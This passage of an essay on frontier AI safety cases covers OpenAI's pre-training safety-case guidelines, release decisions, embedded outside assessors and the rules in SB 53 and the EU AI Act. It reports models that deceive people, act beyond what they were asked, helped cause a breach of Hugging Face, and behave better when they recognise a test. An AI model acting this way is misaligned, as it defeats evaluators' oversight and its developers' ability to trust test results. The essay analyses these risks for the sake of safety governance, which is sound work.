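Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August steps, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the result and describes the release. OpenAI was right to act in August, while the result was still uncertain. If it had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, the weaker precautions would have stayed in place during those weeks.

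Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A few new, working attacks on well-protected systems would be enough to show that a model can attack such systems, with no need for a confidence bound. Once a developer has shown that its model has this ability, it has to argue that its safeguards will keep people from using the ability to do harm.

Safeguards that block almost every harmful attempt can still fail against somebody who tries many times. Suppose they stop 99.9% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, somebody who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. If the company notices and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%. The safety argument then depends on how quickly the company notices and how easily the attacker can open another account, which the 99.9% figure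 doesn't measure. Attackers also learn from each failure, so a test with a fixed list of harmful requests may overestimate how well the safeguards will work against a determined attacker.

A release decision can also come too late to prevent harm. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased model that OpenAI hasn't publicly named also played a key role, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Users didn't have access to that model, so no argument about what would happen after its release could have prevented the breach.

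### A safety case before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for a decision that comes before release, whether to start or continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

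The procedure, as 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes it for a Chinese financial news site, goes as follows:

1. The training team writes the case. It covers how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the computer systems contain the model, and how monitoring would catch what gets through.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
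3. The training team responds to the report.
4. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
5. If a new finding could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

The writer of the dissenting report is responsible for finding defeaters. The report would be most useful if the writer's career didn't depend on the run going ahead. The guidelines do address incentives for the senior leader of a run, who is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and whose performance reviews take safety into account.

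A training run is harder to approve when each reviewer has a veto than when a majority decides. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a run. If they judge independently, a majority would approve the run half the time, but all three would approve it only one time in eight. Reviewers who work for the same company, read the same document and feel the same pressure from competitors won't be fully independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The head of research may want the run to go ahead, but giving that person a veto does no harm because a veto can only stop the run.

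The fifth step is change impact analysis with a deadline. The weld team could take a week to decide whether a new finding affected Goal 6, because the approved model wouldn't change in the meantime. A model in training keeps changing, so under the guidelines, training pauses before the analysis begins. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company keeps unalterable records of the model's actions for investigators. After a serious incident, it should publish the conclusions and the changes it has made.

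OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, but it had already shown that it could stop a run. A company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. The largest planned run remained on hold until smaller ones had produced "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI is also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A pass condition for resuming a run would be a useful addition, since "more evidence" is as vague as "finds cracks reliably". OpenAI should set that condition before the smaller runs finish.

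### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On the day the guidelines appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

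These are alignment failures, meaning that the model tends to do things its developer doesn't want. The cyber threshold concerns what a model can do if somebody asks. A model could be harmless in one respect and dangerous in the other, so a release decision needs evidence about both.

The decision shows that OpenAI's process can block a release, even of the company's newest model. How strict the process is depends on how much deception the bar allows and on what happens to the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (November 2026). A pass on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be weak evidence for the same reason as a pass on the weld team's reused images. New examples of deception are also much harder to collect than new welds.

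### Models that recognise tests

Language models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline. Later models are probably better at this.

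A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. But models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour only in tests.

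The effect on a test result is simple to calculate. If a model recognises a share s of its tests, misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it doesn't, then

```
measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b
```

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of its tests as tests. It never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If it misclassifies only 5% of real conversations as tests, its rate in use is 4.75%, and running more tests wouldn't close that gap.

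Evaluators could correct for changes in a model's behaviour during testing if they knew which tests it had recognised. The model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it can also suspect one without mentioning it. Tests built from real conversations should help, because they are harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

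When a model recognises that it is being tested, some results lose more of their value as evidence than others. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception counts against it even if it recognised every test, since a model that deceives people when it knows they are checking gives no reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model that writes a working attack has the ability, while a failure could mean that it didn't try. The inability argument relies on such failures, which gives developers another reason to stop depending on it.

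### Outside assessors with a desk inside

A system card is a report in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, and the developer chooses which results to include. Readers usually can't see the test transcripts behind a reported percentage or find out how many earlier versions failed. Outside assessors now work inside two of the companies that develop these models, and they may be able to check both the transcripts and the number of failures.

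Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Transluce and Goodfire (which study how models work internally). Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

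Some redaction is hard to avoid, because a full account of how a model found a security flaw would help attackers. The delays matter more than the redaction, because a warning published two months after launch is too late to change that release, though it can inform the next one. The companies could reduce this problem without revealing secrets by stating, with each release, whether the assessors had finished and whether they agreed with the decision.

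Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to having resident bank examiners. But bank examiners work for an authority with legal power over the bank, while METR can only report what it finds and depends on Anthropic for access. The arrangement is still a large improvement on a system card that nobody outside the company has checked.

### For and against frontier safety cases

In their general paper on safety cases, Buhl and colleagues start from the modest principle that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case is one way to do this. Its main benefit is that a critic can find the weak step in the argument. For example, a reader of the hospital argument can accept the 300 failures and still dispute whether the copied network resembles a real hospital's.

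Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think those for frontier AI have lost much of what made them useful in other industries. These cases start too late, and they often begin with the claim and skip the hazard analysis. In older industries, engineers first list what could cause harm, then remove each hazard or make it less likely or less severe, and record who accepts the remaining risk. To keep a model from helping with chemical or biological weapons, for example, a developer might first look at the training data, then train the model to refuse, then add further protection because refusals sometimes fail.

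One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, with "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues also ask whether a model with a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much damage. It should count as a hazard even when it could do less, because the same underlying fault can cause both small and large failures, and developers have a chance to notice it in the small ones.

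Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on extreme risks. They suggest the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop once further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, so if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability of it produces an infinite risk, and no cost is disproportionate to that. Someone still has to set a finite limit on the acceptable probability, as aviation did with its one-in-a-billion rule.

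Their example, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact and covers two hazards, deceptive models and weapons-related abilities. Each branch includes controls during development, at deployment and afterward. This structure is better than a single test before release. The evidence comes from published research, not from tests of one system, and includes the Apollo and OpenAI study in which covert actions became rarer. If the models behaved well partly because they recognised the tests, that evidence is weaker, and a better argument can't fix it.

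Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection in his post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). As Feakins and colleagues summarise it, safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people reason, and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An employee will find it much harder to put the chance of disaster at 5% when they have to explain why the risk is acceptable than when they only have to report it.

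Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development, and that Greenblatt is repeating an old criticism of badly made ones. This is true, but the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be a proper one. The OpenAI guidelines offer a practical compromise by requiring both a case for the run and a separate assessment from somebody looking for faults. They also partly answer the complaint that frontier safety cases start too late. Comparing the two documents over many runs, and with what later went wrong, could show whether writing the case makes people too optimistic.

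### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, as TensorFeed reports. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with them.

| | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Mainly those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
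| Evidence at release | A public report summarising the assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and the role of outside evaluators | Evaluations of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave, and under the Code a report to the EU's AI Office |
| Acceptable risk | The developer sets its own thresholds in a published framework | Under the Code, the developer sets criteria and justifies them |
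| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 legally requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But vague thresholds are harder to violate, so the law may encourage developers to keep theirs vague. The state also receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, which matters after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

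The Code comes closer to requiring a safety case. It requires a report justifying why the remaining risks are acceptable, describing the safety margins, and stating the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Listing such conditions would improve any evidence record. For the hospital argument, one condition might be that someone gives the model better tools for breaking into networks.

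In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet both sets of rules. The company still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

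Unlike aircraft makers, developers do not need a regulator's approval before release under either law. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model later, and both laws let the developer run most of the tests itself. OpenAI has backed two more California bills that could strengthen outside checks. SB 813 covers infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors.
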